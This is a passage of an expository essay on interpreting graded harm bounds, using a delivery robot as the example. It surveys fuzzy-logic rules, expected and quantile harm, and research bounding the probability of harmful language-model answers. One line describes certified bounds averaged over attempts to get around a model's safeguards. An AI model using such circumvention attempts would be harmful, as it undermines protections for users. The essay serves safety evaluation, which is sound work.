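| Squares | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.36 | below 0.04 | no harm, scraped wall, bruised foot |

On an ordinal scale, the theorem guarantees only that every reachable outcome is less harmful than the reference case, a bruised foot. This guarantee is the same in all three rows.

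If the threshold stayed at 0.2, it would set a different standard in each row. A regulator who required "harm degree below 0.2" from three companies, each using one of these numberings, would forbid one company from scraping walls and allow another to bruise feet. The regulator could prevent this by naming the bruised foot in the rule, but would have to describe it in some detail, since a bruised foot can mean anything from a sore toe to a week on crutches.

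### Constants in a logic

The ordinary formulas of Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller degree, cannot refer to 0.2. Baaz and Gamsakhurdia (2024) point out in *Gödel logics* that the logic's properties depend only on the order of its truth values. For example, if the truth values are 0, c and 1, the same formulas are valid for every c between 0 and 1.

To state the bound with a number, the designers have to add a constant, a symbol that always has the same degree. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) describes Rational Pavelka Logic, which adds a constant to Łukasiewicz logic for every fraction from 0 to 1. Adding these constants doesn't change which renumberings of the degrees are allowed, because Łukasiewicz's rules already allow none.

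In Gödel logic, adding constants for particular degrees limits how the degrees can be renumbered. If the designers name 0.2, they may use only increasing renumberings that keep 0, 0.2 and 1 in place. A broken wrist's degree of harm can still change from 0.6 to 0.21 or 0.99, but it can't fall below 0.2. If they name every fraction, only the renumbering that changes nothing is left, because an increasing function that keeps every fraction in place must also keep the numbers between them in place. Pischke (2017), in *Infinitary Propositional Gödel Logics with Rational Constants Embed Reals*, proves a related result within the logic itself. With infinitely long formulas, constants for the fractions are enough to define a constant for every irrational number.

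The designers can thus get an absolute scale just by adding constants, without learning anything about harm. *A Godel Modal Logic* (2009) includes "book-keeping axioms" for such constants. These axioms give only the order of the constants. Someone still has to add the premise that a bruised foot is harmful to degree 0.2.

Reference cases can do the same work without numerals. Let w be a sentence that always has the harm degree of a scraped wall. In Gödel logic, "if harmful, then w" is fully true exactly when the harm degree is no higher than the wall's. The formula

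G(harmful → w)

is therefore fully true when the robot never does anything more harmful than scraping a wall. With the robot's five outcomes, this is equivalent to the theorem about 0.2.

### A constant without a case

Suppose instead that nobody has described an outcome with a degree of 0.2. The designers have published a scraped wall at 0.1 and a broken wrist at 0.6. Their model also contains many unlisted bruises and sprains in between. On an ordinal scale, they could keep the two published degrees and still change 0.2 to 0.11 or 0.59, shifting the degrees around it to preserve the order. The manager can therefore conclude from "below 0.2" only that no reachable outcome is as harmful as a broken wrist. The theorem may or may not rule out a sprained ankle.

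The designers could solve this by describing an outcome at the boundary, or by listing what the theorem excludes. On an interval scale with published ends, 0.2 means one fifth of the way from no harm to a death, even without an example at 0.2. The manager would still need an example to recognize how much harm that is.

Thresholds without a reference case also appear in research papers. In an example from *Quantitative Model Checking of Linear-Time Properties Based on Generalized Possibility Measures* (Li, 2016), a doctor may conclude that a patient has "basically recovered" after a week of treatment if the calculated value is at least 0.8. Li does not explain why the threshold is 0.8. In the same example, "excellent" health counts as "basically recovered" to degree 0.8. Excellent health could therefore serve as a reference case, but Li does not present it as one.

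Reference cases are harder to find when a neural network produces the degrees. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) train a network to look at pictures of small game worlds and give every square a degree for concepts such as "wall" and "lava". The network learns from yes-or-no labels for whole games, such as whether the player ever reached the goal. A square either contains lava or does not, so an output of 0.2 can't mean a mild form of lava, and no training label shows what 0.2 should look like. If a company proved a bound of 0.2 on a similar output for "harmful", it would have to find and publish scenes that the network puts near 0.2 before the manager could interpret the bound.

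### Possibility-based model checking

Some researchers combine degrees of harm with degrees of possibility. In Li's 2016 paper, every step from one state to another has a possibility from 0 to 1, and the possibility Po(π) of a run π is that of its least possible step. The possibility that the system eventually enters a fuzzy set of states B is

Po(eventually B) = the supremum, over all runs π, of min(Po(π), the supremum of B(sₜ) over time)

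For the robot, B is the fuzzy set "harmful". For each run, the formula takes the smaller of the run's possibility and its highest harm degree. It then takes the largest of these values over all runs.

Suppose the model has a run with possibility 0.1 in which the robot kills somebody, and a run with possibility 1 in which it scrapes a wall. Each run contributes 0.1. If no other run contributes more, the harm degree is 0.1, so a company could truthfully say that it stays below 0.2 even though the robot can kill. In a model with finitely many values, the bound means that no run with a possibility of 0.2 or more contains anything as harmful as a bruised foot. In the 2025 paper, Li proves a general version of this for properties that a run either has or lacks. The possibility of such a property is at least r exactly when some run has the property and uses only steps with a possibility of at least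 r.

The formula also requires possibilities and harm degrees to be on a common scale, because it takes the smaller of the two. If the designers replaced only the possibilities with their square roots, the fatal run would contribute 0.316 and exceed the bound of 0.2. Li describes a state's label as the "possibility or truth value" of a statement, so 0.2 could mean either "slightly harmful" or "slightly possible that it is harmful". The manager would need to know which the designers meant.

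The possibility of "always safe" is high as long as one sufficiently possible run is safe throughout, whatever happens in the other runs. A guarantee about all runs requires the companion measure, necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite event. Li notes that an event is certain when its necessity is 1, but may still not happen when only its possibility is 1.

### Four misreadings

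Someone advertising the robot might use the bound of 0.2 to call it "80 per cent safe". Even if "safe" means "not harmful", and the degree of "not harmful" is 1 minus the degree of "harmful", the 80 per cent is not a share of deliveries, people, outcomes or anything else. If the designers had published the square roots of the harm degrees instead, the same proof would give a bound of about 0.45, and the robot would be "55 per cent safe".

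The theorem limits the degree of harm in every run, which doesn't mean that the robot does harm in fewer than a fifth of its runs. A robot can scrape a wall in every run and still satisfy the theorem, but breaking a wrist in one run out of a million violates it. Frigeri and colleagues illustrate the difference between a probability and a degree with power outages. If the probability of an outage tomorrow is 3.8%, it becomes 1 or 0 by the end of tomorrow, depending on whether an outage happened. But if "the number of outages tomorrow will be low" is true to degree 0.038, there will be many outages, and counting them need not move the degree to 0 or 1.

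Degrees of possibility are not frequencies either. In an example from Li and Li, a doctor with incomplete data gives a patient's possible illnesses degrees of 1 for a cold, 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.3 for bronchitis, which add up to 1.8.

The reading "at most a fifth as bad as the worst case" is partly right if the engineer's judgements of steps support an interval scale with no harm at 0 and a death at 1. Everything the robot does in the model then lies less than a fifth of the way from no harm to a death. A ranking alone does not support this, because taking square roots of the degrees preserves the ranking but turns a fifth into about 45 per cent. The "worst case" is also only the outcome the designers put at 1, and on the scale that ends at a fatal fire, the same robot would be at most a tenth as bad.

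Finally, the bound doesn't guarantee that everything the robot does is close to harmless, though the manager may think so because 0.2 looks small. A ranking gives the order of outcomes but not the distances between them, so the designers could just as well have given the scraped wall 0.89 and the bruised foot 0.9. On an interval scale, how close a degree is to 0 depends on which outcome has degree 1. Suppose the engineer judges the collapse of the whole building to be a hundred times as far from no harm as one death, and the company gives the collapse a degree of 1. A broken wrist then has a degree of 0.006, so a robot that breaks somebody's wrist every day satisfies the bound "below 0.01".

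## Combining graded guarantees across components and inference steps

Suppose the designers prove separately that five components of the robot each have a harm degree below 0.2: the wheels, the lifting arm, the battery, the door opener and the loudspeaker. The building manager wants a bound for the whole robot.

### Five components below 0.2

If the robot is harmful whenever at least one component is, its harm degree is the degree of "the wheels are harmful, or the arm is harmful, or …". The bound then depends on the rule for "or":

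| Rule for "or" | Bound for the robot | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of x and y | 0.2 | Harms do not accumulate, so only the worst component counts |
| x + y − xy | 1 − 0.8⁵, about 0.672 | Each component adds up to a fifth of the distance still left to full harm |
| x + y, up to 1 | 1 | Harms accumulate in full |

The bound of 1 is almost useless. Five degrees below 0.2 add up to less than 1, so the bound still excludes outcomes whose degree of harm is exactly 1, such as a death, but with a sixth component it excludes nothing.

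The maximum gives the lowest bound of any t-conorm, so a company that may choose the rule can always advertise 0.2. At the other extreme, Klement and colleagues describe the "drastic sum", which gives 1 whenever at least two components have harm degrees above 0.

On an ordinal scale, the maximum is the only one of the three rules that can be used. Suppose the designers publish the squares of their degrees, so that each component has a bound of 0.04. The maximum then gives the robot a bound of 0.04, which is still the degree of a bruised foot. The second rule gives 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 0.185, and the third gives 0.2. A broken wrist now has a degree of 0.36, so both of these bounds rule it out, although they allowed it before the squaring and the components haven't changed.

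The choice of constant also matters once bounds are added. For a single component with the robot's five possible outcomes, "below 0.2" and "below 0.11" exclude the same injuries. But five bounds of 0.11 add up to 0.55, which rules out a broken wrist, while five bounds of 0.2 add up to 1, which does not.

Taking the maximum still requires all five degrees to be on one scale, so teams that numbered their outcomes separately must first calibrate them against the same reference outcome, such as a bruised foot. The maximum is also crude, since five scraped walls get 0.1, the same as one. An interval scale would not fix this, because the engineer would still have to judge how harmful five scraped walls are together.

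If the degrees are shares of a panel, we can work out when each rule is correct. Suppose fewer than 20 people in a hundred object to each of the robot's five components, and anyone who objects to a component also objects to the robot. If the same people object every time, fewer than 20 object to the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "voting semantics" like this, in which every voter has a fixed level of scepticism and the maximum is the correct rule for "or". If objections to different components are statistically independent, up to about two thirds of the panel object to the robot. If the groups do not overlap at all, up to 95 people object. Adding the shares gives the only one of these bounds that holds however the groups overlap.

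### Components that are harmful only together

All these rules give the robot a harm degree of 0 if every component has a degree of 0. But a door opener that opens any door and wheels that follow any open route may each be harmless alone, and together they can send the robot down a staircase.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that software agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Its smallest example has three capabilities, one of which is forbidden and can be reached only by combining the other two. If two agents each have a different one of those two, neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can.

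*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two families of numbered agents that can send each other numbers. Every agent is safe in isolation, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when both agents have the same number. Testing an agent with many partners could therefore miss the only dangerous one. In this setting, one can still decide whether a given system is safe by running the whole system, but the number of steps to check grows exponentially with the number of agents.

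The order in which components act can matter too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the joint output of interacting language models can change greatly when the models act in a different order. A t-conorm gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs, so it cannot represent this effect.

Whatever rule they use for "or", the designers therefore need a further proof that the whole robot, as modeled, does no harm beyond what its components do separately.

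### Graded modus ponens

Degrees also combine within a single argument if its steps are only nearly true. In 1979 the logician Jan Pavelka developed a logic for such arguments, building on ideas of Joseph Goguen. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, present a simplified version. Its proofs consist of pairs (A, r), each of which means that the sentence A is true at least to degree r. The main rule is graded modus ponens:

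from (A, r) and (if A then B, s), infer (B, r ⊗ s)

Here ⊗ is again the t-norm for "and". If r and s are both 1, this is the ordinary rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B".

Gerla (2017), in *Vagueness and Formal Fuzzy Logic*, stresses that r is a constraint on the truth degree, not the truth degree itself. One proof may show that a sentence is true to a degree of at least 0.7, and another that it is true to a degree of at least 0.8. The proofs are consistent, and we can keep the higher bound.

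Suppose the designers want to show that it is safe for the robot to bump into somebody at 30 centimetres per second. They take it as fully true that a bump at 10 centimetres per second is safe. They then add ten premises of the form "if a bump at this speed is safe, so is a bump 2 centimetres per second faster", each true to a degree of at least 0.98.

| Logic | What a degree of at least 0.98 for "if A then B" means | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
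|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | B is at least as true as A, or B is true at least to degree 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Product | B's degree is at least 98% of A's | 0.817 | 0.364 |
| Łukasiewicz | B's degree is at most 0.02 lower than A's | 0.80 | 0 |

If "harmful" means "not safe" and its degree is 1 minus the degree of "safe", the product rule gives a harm degree of at most 0.183, which satisfies the bound "below 0.2". Łukasiewicz's rule gives at most 0.20, which narrowly fails the bound because it allows a degree of exactly 0.2.

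The logics give different results in the original example only because an implication of degree 0.98 is a different premise in each (see the second column of the table). Suppose the safety degree falls by 0.02 at each step, from 1 to 0.80. In Łukasiewicz logic, all ten implications then have degree 0.98. In product logic, their degrees fall from 0.98 to 0.80/0.82, or about 0.976, and in Gödel logic they fall from 0.98 to 0.80. If the designers use each logic with its own degrees, all three chains give exactly 0.80.

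An engineer who says that a step is "98 per cent right" has not yet given the designers a usable premise, because the phrase has two possible meanings. It could mean that safety falls by at most one fiftieth of the scale. The engineer can check that claim if their judgements of steps support an interval scale with fixed ends, and the ten-step calculation is then ordinary subtraction. It could also mean that the step preserves at least 98 per cent of the existing safety, which requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful.

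On an ordinal scale, only the Gödel premise makes sense, provided 0.98 is tied to a reference case. But under that premise, safety cannot decline gradually below the reference case, however many steps there are. This is the paradox of the heap again, and Gerla considers logics based on the minimum inadequate for vagueness partly because they cannot deal with it.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they compare harms. Some hold that enough torture is worse than any number of mild headaches. Critics construct a series of harms from torture to mild headaches, each only slightly milder than the one before, and argue that enough of one harm in the series must then be worse than any amount of the next. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, tests this argument with ten graded versions of transitivity for "at least as bad as". In one version, "a is at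 least as bad as c" must be at least as true as the less true of "a is at least as bad as b" and "b is at least as bad as c". The argument is valid with strong versions of transitivity and invalid with weaker ones. Knutsson tentatively finds almost all the versions that make it valid intuitively problematic, though a few moderately strong ones may be acceptable.

### Soundness and completeness

A graded proof system is sound if every bound it proves on a sentence's degree holds under every assignment of degrees that satisfies the premises. It is complete if, for every sentence, its proofs can reach or come as close as we like to the highest lower bound that holds under all those assignments.

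In the bump example, all three bounds are the best possible. The Łukasiewicz premises allow the degrees to fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.80, so no sound proof can guarantee more than 0.80. The product premises allow each degree to be 98% of the one before, so the last can be 0.817. The Gödel premises allow every degree after the first to be 0.98.

We cannot tell from soundness and completeness which bound is right for bumps, because both concern only how proofs relate to assignments that follow the chosen logic's rules. A logic can be sound and complete even if its "and" is unsuitable.

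Completeness may still be a reason to prefer Łukasiewicz logic. *Fuzzy Sets and Formal Logics* (Godo and Gottwald, 2015) explains that Pavelka's kind of completeness fails for other t-norm logics because only Łukasiewicz logic has both a continuous "and" and a continuous "if". For example, suppose infinitely many premises state that a harm degree is at most 1/2, at most 1/3, at most 1/4 and so on. Together they imply that the degree is 0, so "not harmful" is fully true. A finite proof can use only finitely many of these premises, so it can't rule out a small positive degree. In Łukasiewicz logic, "not harmful" would then still have a degree close to 1, and longer proofs can give lower bounds closer to 1. In product logic, "not harmful" has degree 0 whenever the harm degree is positive, so no finite proof gives a lower bound above 0.

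But this advantage disappears for simpler arguments. *Rational fuzzy attribute logic* (Vychodil, 2015) proves completeness for a logic of if-then rules, which covers chains like the ten bumps, with both Łukasiewicz's rules and the product. *Fuzzy inequational logic* (2014) shows that completeness holds for every structure of truth degrees it considers, but only in a fragment without "if". For the full logics, Godo and Gottwald describe work by Petr Cintula that restores completeness by adding rules with infinitely many premises. Continuity makes a proof system convenient, but it is not evidence about how safety declines with speed.

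Completeness also does not guarantee a proof of the exact bound. There may be proofs for 0.79, 0.799, 0.7999 and so on, but none for 0.8. But if the best bound is above 0.8, some finite proof gives more than 0.8. Designers who search for a proof should therefore leave a small margin.

### Probabilities in the same chain

It is better to choose a rule by what the degrees stand for. Hájek and colleagues prove that if the degrees are probabilities or shares, Łukasiewicz's rule always gives a correct lower bound. In the bump example, the conclusion can fail only if at least one of the ten implications fails. If each fails with probability at most 0.02, the conclusion fails with probability at most 0.20, however the failures are related. The product rule gives 0.817, which requires an assumption such as independence, and the minimum rule gives 0.98, which requires the failures to coincide.

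People who assess safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) use two of these rules to combine confidences. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares adding up the doubts about each step, which is Łukasiewicz's rule, with multiplying the confidences. In its example, adding the doubts gives the main claim a confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives it a small positive one. The results tend to be closer when confidence in each step is high.

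Degrees of truth are not probabilities. The designers should not chain an implication that is true to degree 0.98 with one they are 98 per cent sure of, because the result would be neither a degree of safety nor a level of confidence.

### Gerla's criticisms

Gerla prefers graded proofs to other formal fuzzy logics but doubts that they are a satisfactory model of vagueness, partly because they give only lower bounds. If "and" is the minimum and "not" is Zadeh's, "harmful and not harmful" is never true to a degree above 0.5. A graded proof system gives this sentence a lower bound of 0, which is uninformative because every degree is at least 0.

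This matters for the robot because a guarantee about harm is an upper bound. The designers can either prove that "not harmful" is true at least to degree 0.8, if they accept that negation turns degree x into 1 − x, or add a constant for 0.2 and prove "if harmful, then 0.2". Gerla accepts that constants can express upper bounds, but objects elsewhere that nobody talks this way. The objection is fair for a model of everyday speech, but not for a technical specification. Gerla would rather allow intervals such as "between 0.4 and 0.6".

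Another complaint is that the formalism is too rigid. People adjust their degrees as they learn and negotiate, and after a slight adjustment an assignment may no longer satisfy the premises at all. If one implication has degree 0.979 instead of 0.98, the designers' premises are false and their theorem guarantees nothing. Gerla suggests that the assignment should still satisfy the premises to some degree.

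The designers can partly answer this by recalculating. If every implication has degree 0.97, the conclusion's bound is 0.97 with the minimum, 0.737 with the product and 0.70 with Łukasiewicz's rule. They can also publish the bound as a function of the premises, so that the manager can see how much an error in a premise would change it.

Běhounek (2012), in *Plurivaluationistic Models of Vagueness in Logic-based Fuzzy Mathematics*, agrees with Smith that a vague word has no unique membership function, and recommends formal fuzzy logic as the way to account for this. A graded theorem holds for every assignment that satisfies its premises, so designers do not have to find a single correct assignment. But they must choose premises weak enough to hold under every acceptable assignment. If the acceptable degrees for an implication range from 0.97 to 0.99, they have to use 0.97.

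The connectives are harder to defend, because the designers cannot currently justify their rule for "and" by appealing to how people talk. Gerla cites the linguist Uli Sauerland, who points to experiments in which many people accept "Luise is both tall and not tall" as a description of a borderline case. No t-norm can make that sentence fully true, because the degree of an "and" sentence never exceeds the smaller of its two parts' degrees. In *Vagueness in language*, Sauerland allows that Hájek's more general framework may help.

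The designers can't get the 0.98s from logic either. The logician Rohit Parikh asked how fuzzy logic would settle a dispute between somebody who calls President de Klerk African to degree 0.8 and somebody who says 0.2. Hájek replied that the degrees of simple sentences lie outside logic, just as classical logic does not determine which simple sentences are true. This is a good defence of the logic, but the designers must still justify their premises by other means.

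Gerla agrees with Enric Trillas that fuzzy logic is closer to an experimental science than to a formal one. The designers could therefore ask the engineer to judge a bump at 30 centimetres per second directly, on the same scale as the slower bumps. If the engineer rates its safety at 0.5, all three chains are wrong about the bump, and the designers have to revise the premises whichever logic they chose.

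## Bounds on average, total and probable harm

A robot that carries parcels past people all day will probably bruise somebody's foot eventually, so its designers may be unable to prove that its harm degree always stays below 0.2. They could still prove a limit on its average harm, its total harm over a run, or how often it causes serious harm. These theorems require the scale to carry different amounts of information.

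### Expected harm

Suppose the designers prove that the expected harm of a run is at most 0.2, where a run's harm is the degree of its worst moment. The expected harm is the average of the possible degrees, weighted by their probabilities. A robot that kills somebody in one run in five and is otherwise harmless has an expected harm of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. It satisfies the new theorem, but the theorem about every moment would rule it out.

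Like the comparison of policies A and B, this bound needs at least an interval scale. In the original numbers, the robot's expected harm and the degree of a bruised foot are both 0.2. If we square all the degrees, the degree of the bruised foot drops to 0.04, while the robot's expected harm stays at 0.2.

A bound on the average also limits the probability of serious harm, but only loosely. By Markov's inequality, if no outcome has a degree of harm below 0, a broken wrist (0.6) or worse can happen in at most a third of runs, because a third of runs at 0.6 would already bring the average to the bound of 0.2. To guarantee with this inequality that the robot breaks a wrist in at most one run in 10,000, the designers would have to prove a bound of 0.00006 on the average.

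### A bound on a learned cost

Some researchers have proved bounds on expected harm for language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model to be helpful while limiting its "cost", a number for how harmful an answer is. The costs come from a second neural network, which learns from people's judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is more harmful. If C is the cost, the probability that people judge answer y more harmful than answer z is

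1 / (1 + exp(−(C(y) − C(z))))

The method sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest. The candidate then answers the reserved prompts, and a standard statistical formula gives an upper confidence limit for its expected cost. If this limit is no higher than a chosen threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning a model whose expected cost is above the threshold is at most δ, which the method's user chooses. The proof assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the reserved prompts, and that the average cost in a sample is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of getting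 through 30 trials without a failure, so this is decent evidence that the statistical guarantee holds.

The threshold is harder to defend. Its default value is 0, but the judgements constrain only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the judgements equally well, and a model with an expected cost of −3 would then fail instead of passing. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, partly tied the zero to harm by adding training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. Chittepu and colleagues dropped these terms but kept the threshold at 0.

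The judgements leave even more freedom than this, because people only compared answers to the same prompt. Suppose a new model and an old one each answer two prompts:

| | Cost of new model's answer | Cost of old model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

We can add 10 to both costs for prompt 2 without contradicting any judgement. The averages become 6.5 and 7.5, so the claim "the new model's expected cost is below 2" is false, but the new model's average is still 1 lower than the old model's. The judgements therefore support a claim about how much training reduced the average cost on a set of prompts much better than a claim that the cost is below a fixed number.

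Even the claim about the reduction depends on the assumption that equal differences in cost mean equal differences in harm. The experiments count failures and compare the models' answers, with GPT-4 and the learned costs used for judging, but they don't test this assumption.

### Total harm over a run

In reinforcement learning, designers often limit the total cost of a run, usually with a constrained Markov decision process. This framework assigns a cost to every action in every state and sets a limit for each kind of cost, typically on its expected total. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the framework to models that handle images as well as text.

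As with lists of incidents, we need a real zero to compare the totals of runs that differ in length. Suppose one run has two steps, each with a harm degree of 0.2, and another has five steps, each with a degree of 0.05. The totals are 0.4 and 0.25, so the shorter run looks worse. If we replace every degree x with 0.5x + 0.5, the totals become 1.2 and 2.625, and the longer run looks worse. The order reverses because the renumbering adds 0.5 for every step, even a harmless one.

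The designers could make the runs equally long by adding three harmless steps to the shorter one. After the renumbering, a harmless step has degree 0.5, so the shorter run totals 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7 and is again worse than the longer run at 2.625. But adding these steps means adopting a real zero, because it treats a step that never happened as equal in harm to a harmless step.

Economists have a similar problem when they compare populations of different sizes. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) shows that avoiding impossibility results in these comparisons requires stronger assumptions about how people's utilities are measured than comparing populations of a fixed size does. The steps of a run are like the people in a population, since adding one raises the question of what level of harm or utility counts as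 neutral.

Discounting can remove the need for a zero. If each step counts only 90% as much as the one before, the weights in an endless run add up to 10. The discounted total is then ten times a weighted average, so an interval scale is enough to compare the totals of two endless runs. If runs stop at different times, their weights add up to different amounts, and comparing their totals requires a zero again.

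Even with a real zero, the designers must decide what to count. If the harm degree describes a state, a foot that stays bruised for a minute adds 0.2 at every step, so halving the length of the steps doubles the total. The designers could avoid this by counting each injury once, when it happens. They would still need the engineer to confirm that three bruised feet are as harmful as a broken wrist, because both count equally toward a limit on the total.

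Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't bound the total cost of a conversation, because it treats a whole answer as a single step. The total could be high in a long conversation even if the expected cost of each answer satisfied the bound.

### The probability of reaching a reference case

The designers can avoid arithmetic on harm degrees by proving, for example, that at most one run in 10,000 contains anything at least as harmful as a broken wrist. To check this, we only have to sort runs by whether they contain such harm. An increasing renumbering changes the wrist's degree but leaves every run in the same group. The statement uses arithmetic only on probabilities, which have their own scale, so we can meaningfully call such harm half as likely in one design as in another, even if "half as harmful" has no meaning.

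A bound on a quantile gives the same guarantee in another form. Suppose that in 100 runs the robot does no harm 80 times, scrapes a wall 15 times, bruises a foot 4 times and breaks a wrist once. If we rank the runs from least to most harmful, the 95th is a scraped wall, so the 95% quantile is 0.1, the degree of a scraped wall. If we square the degrees, the quantile becomes 0.01, which is still the degree of a scraped wall. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states in general form that an increasing renumbering changes a quantile in the same way as it changes the data, and that the share of cases at or below a threshold stays the same if the threshold is renumbered too.

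Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023), in *One axiom to rule them all*, prove that quantiles are the only summaries of a probability distribution that change along with the data under every increasing, continuous renumbering. An earlier characterization by Chambers, described in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021), also relied on this property, under the name "ordinal covariance". These theorems are the counterparts for distributions of the result that singled out order statistics for finite lists.

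Quantiles also connect the probabilistic guarantees with the original theorem. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2007) develops a theory of people who judge an action by one quantile of its possible outcomes, and notes that judging by the worst case is the extreme version. The robot's original theorem limits the top quantile of harm, which is the worst case. A 95% guarantee doesn't limit the harm in the worst 5% of runs. A robot that scrapes a wall in 95 of 100 runs and kills somebody in the other five has the same 95% quantile as the robot above.

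The designers can reduce this gap by bounding several probabilities at once. They might prove that the robot causes harm at least as bad as a bruised foot in at most one run in 100, harm at least as bad as a broken wrist in at most one in 10,000, and a death in at most one in 10 million. These bounds only require harms to be ordered by severity. Unlike the original theorem, they also require a believable model of how often people step in front of the robot.

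### Probability bounds for language models

The strictest probabilistic guarantees for language models are bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random from a distribution that anyone with access to the model can calculate. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers can therefore add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they have found to get a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

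In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search this tree by following branches that resemble known harmful answers. The lower bound is correct even if the resemblance is misleading, because it counts only answers that a yes-or-no test has marked as harmful. In three of their experiments, the test looks for words on a short list. When they asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for bomb ingredients, the lower bound was about 4 in 10 million at the usual setting for randomness. Random sampling gave an upper bound of about 5%, with 95% confidence. The true probability could be almost anywhere between these bounds, and only the upper bound could reassure anyone that harmful answers are rare.

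Using the word list requires no assumption about degrees of harm, since an answer either contains a listed word or doesn't. But an answer that names a chemical only to warn against it would also count.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an acceptable answer. The program always explores the most probable unfinished branch next. If it has found that 60% of the probability belongs to acceptable answers and 15% to unacceptable ones, the probability of an acceptable answer must be between 60% and 85%. More exploration can only narrow this range.

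One of their tests uses Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for toxicity, and counts an answer as toxic if the whole answer or any beginning of it scores at least 0.5. They gave five models 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers and limited answers to 32 tokens. A prompt was "safe" if the program could prove that the answer would be non-toxic with at least 90% probability, and "risky" if it could prove the opposite.

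| Model | Risky prompts | Safe prompts | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |

*Lumos* (2025) reports similar bounds, averaged over random attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Many are wide. For seven of its ten prompts, for example, the certified probability that Qwen3-4B answers safely has an upper bound of 100% and a lower bound between 54% and 79%.

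The toxicity certificates use only the order of Detoxify's scores. Squaring every score and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would leave all the numbers in the table unchanged. The certificates lack a reference case, such as a published text that scores close to 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to the chosen test, and a different threshold could give very different certificates.

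For very rare harms, researchers often have to rely on estimates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as harmful if a judge scores it at least 0.75 on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. Here too, only the order of the levels matters. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

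To estimate such probabilities, they alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the altered one. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be too low.

### Averages over the worst cases

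A quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so some researchers limit the average of the worst cases instead. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk and the quantile the value at risk.

Averaging the worst cases again requires the distances between degrees to be meaningful. Suppose the worst ten of 100 runs consist of three broken wrists and seven harmless runs. Their average degree of harm is 0.18, slightly less than the 0.2 of a bruised foot. If the degrees are squared, the average is 0.108, almost three times the foot's 0.04.

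*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can limit either quantity for the toxicity of a model's answers. The model writes several answers to each of a set of prompts, and both people and an automatic scorer rate them. The method then looks for the highest cutoff on the automatic score at which people's ratings of the answers below it still meet the target, with a margin for statistical error. After that, the system needs no human ratings and generates answers until one scores below the cutoff.

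This method uses only the order of the automatic scores. If we square them all, the cutoff moves with them and the method keeps the same answers. The human ratings also need only an order when the target is a quantile, provided somebody ties that target to a reference case. When the target is an average of the worst cases, the ratings need at least an interval scale. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that machine scores have no inherent scale and that rewards learned from people's preferences capture only order. Yet they also suggest using such a reward, with its sign reversed, in place of the human ratings. An average of the reward's worst values is not meaningful if the reward captures only order.

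They tested the method on 10,000 prompts with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and 95% confidence, and it kept toxicity at about the target level or below. No people rated these answers. Detoxify scores were used in place of human ratings, and a deliberately biased version of Detoxify was the automatic scorer. The experiment shows that the statistical method can work with a biased scorer, but it doesn't test whether the distances between people's toxicity ratings are meaningful. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the cutoff over time to extend this kind of control to answers that become more toxic, but it also uses Detoxify in place of people.

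*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a comparison that needs only the order of costs. One model's costs "stochastically dominate" another's if they are at least as high at every quantile. The model with the lower quantiles then also has the lower average, whatever the distances between costs are. The researchers wanted the new model to have lower costs than the old one in this sense. But often neither model dominates the other, so they replaced this condition with one that is easier to train on. The new condition requires the improvements, summed over all quantiles, to be at least 10.

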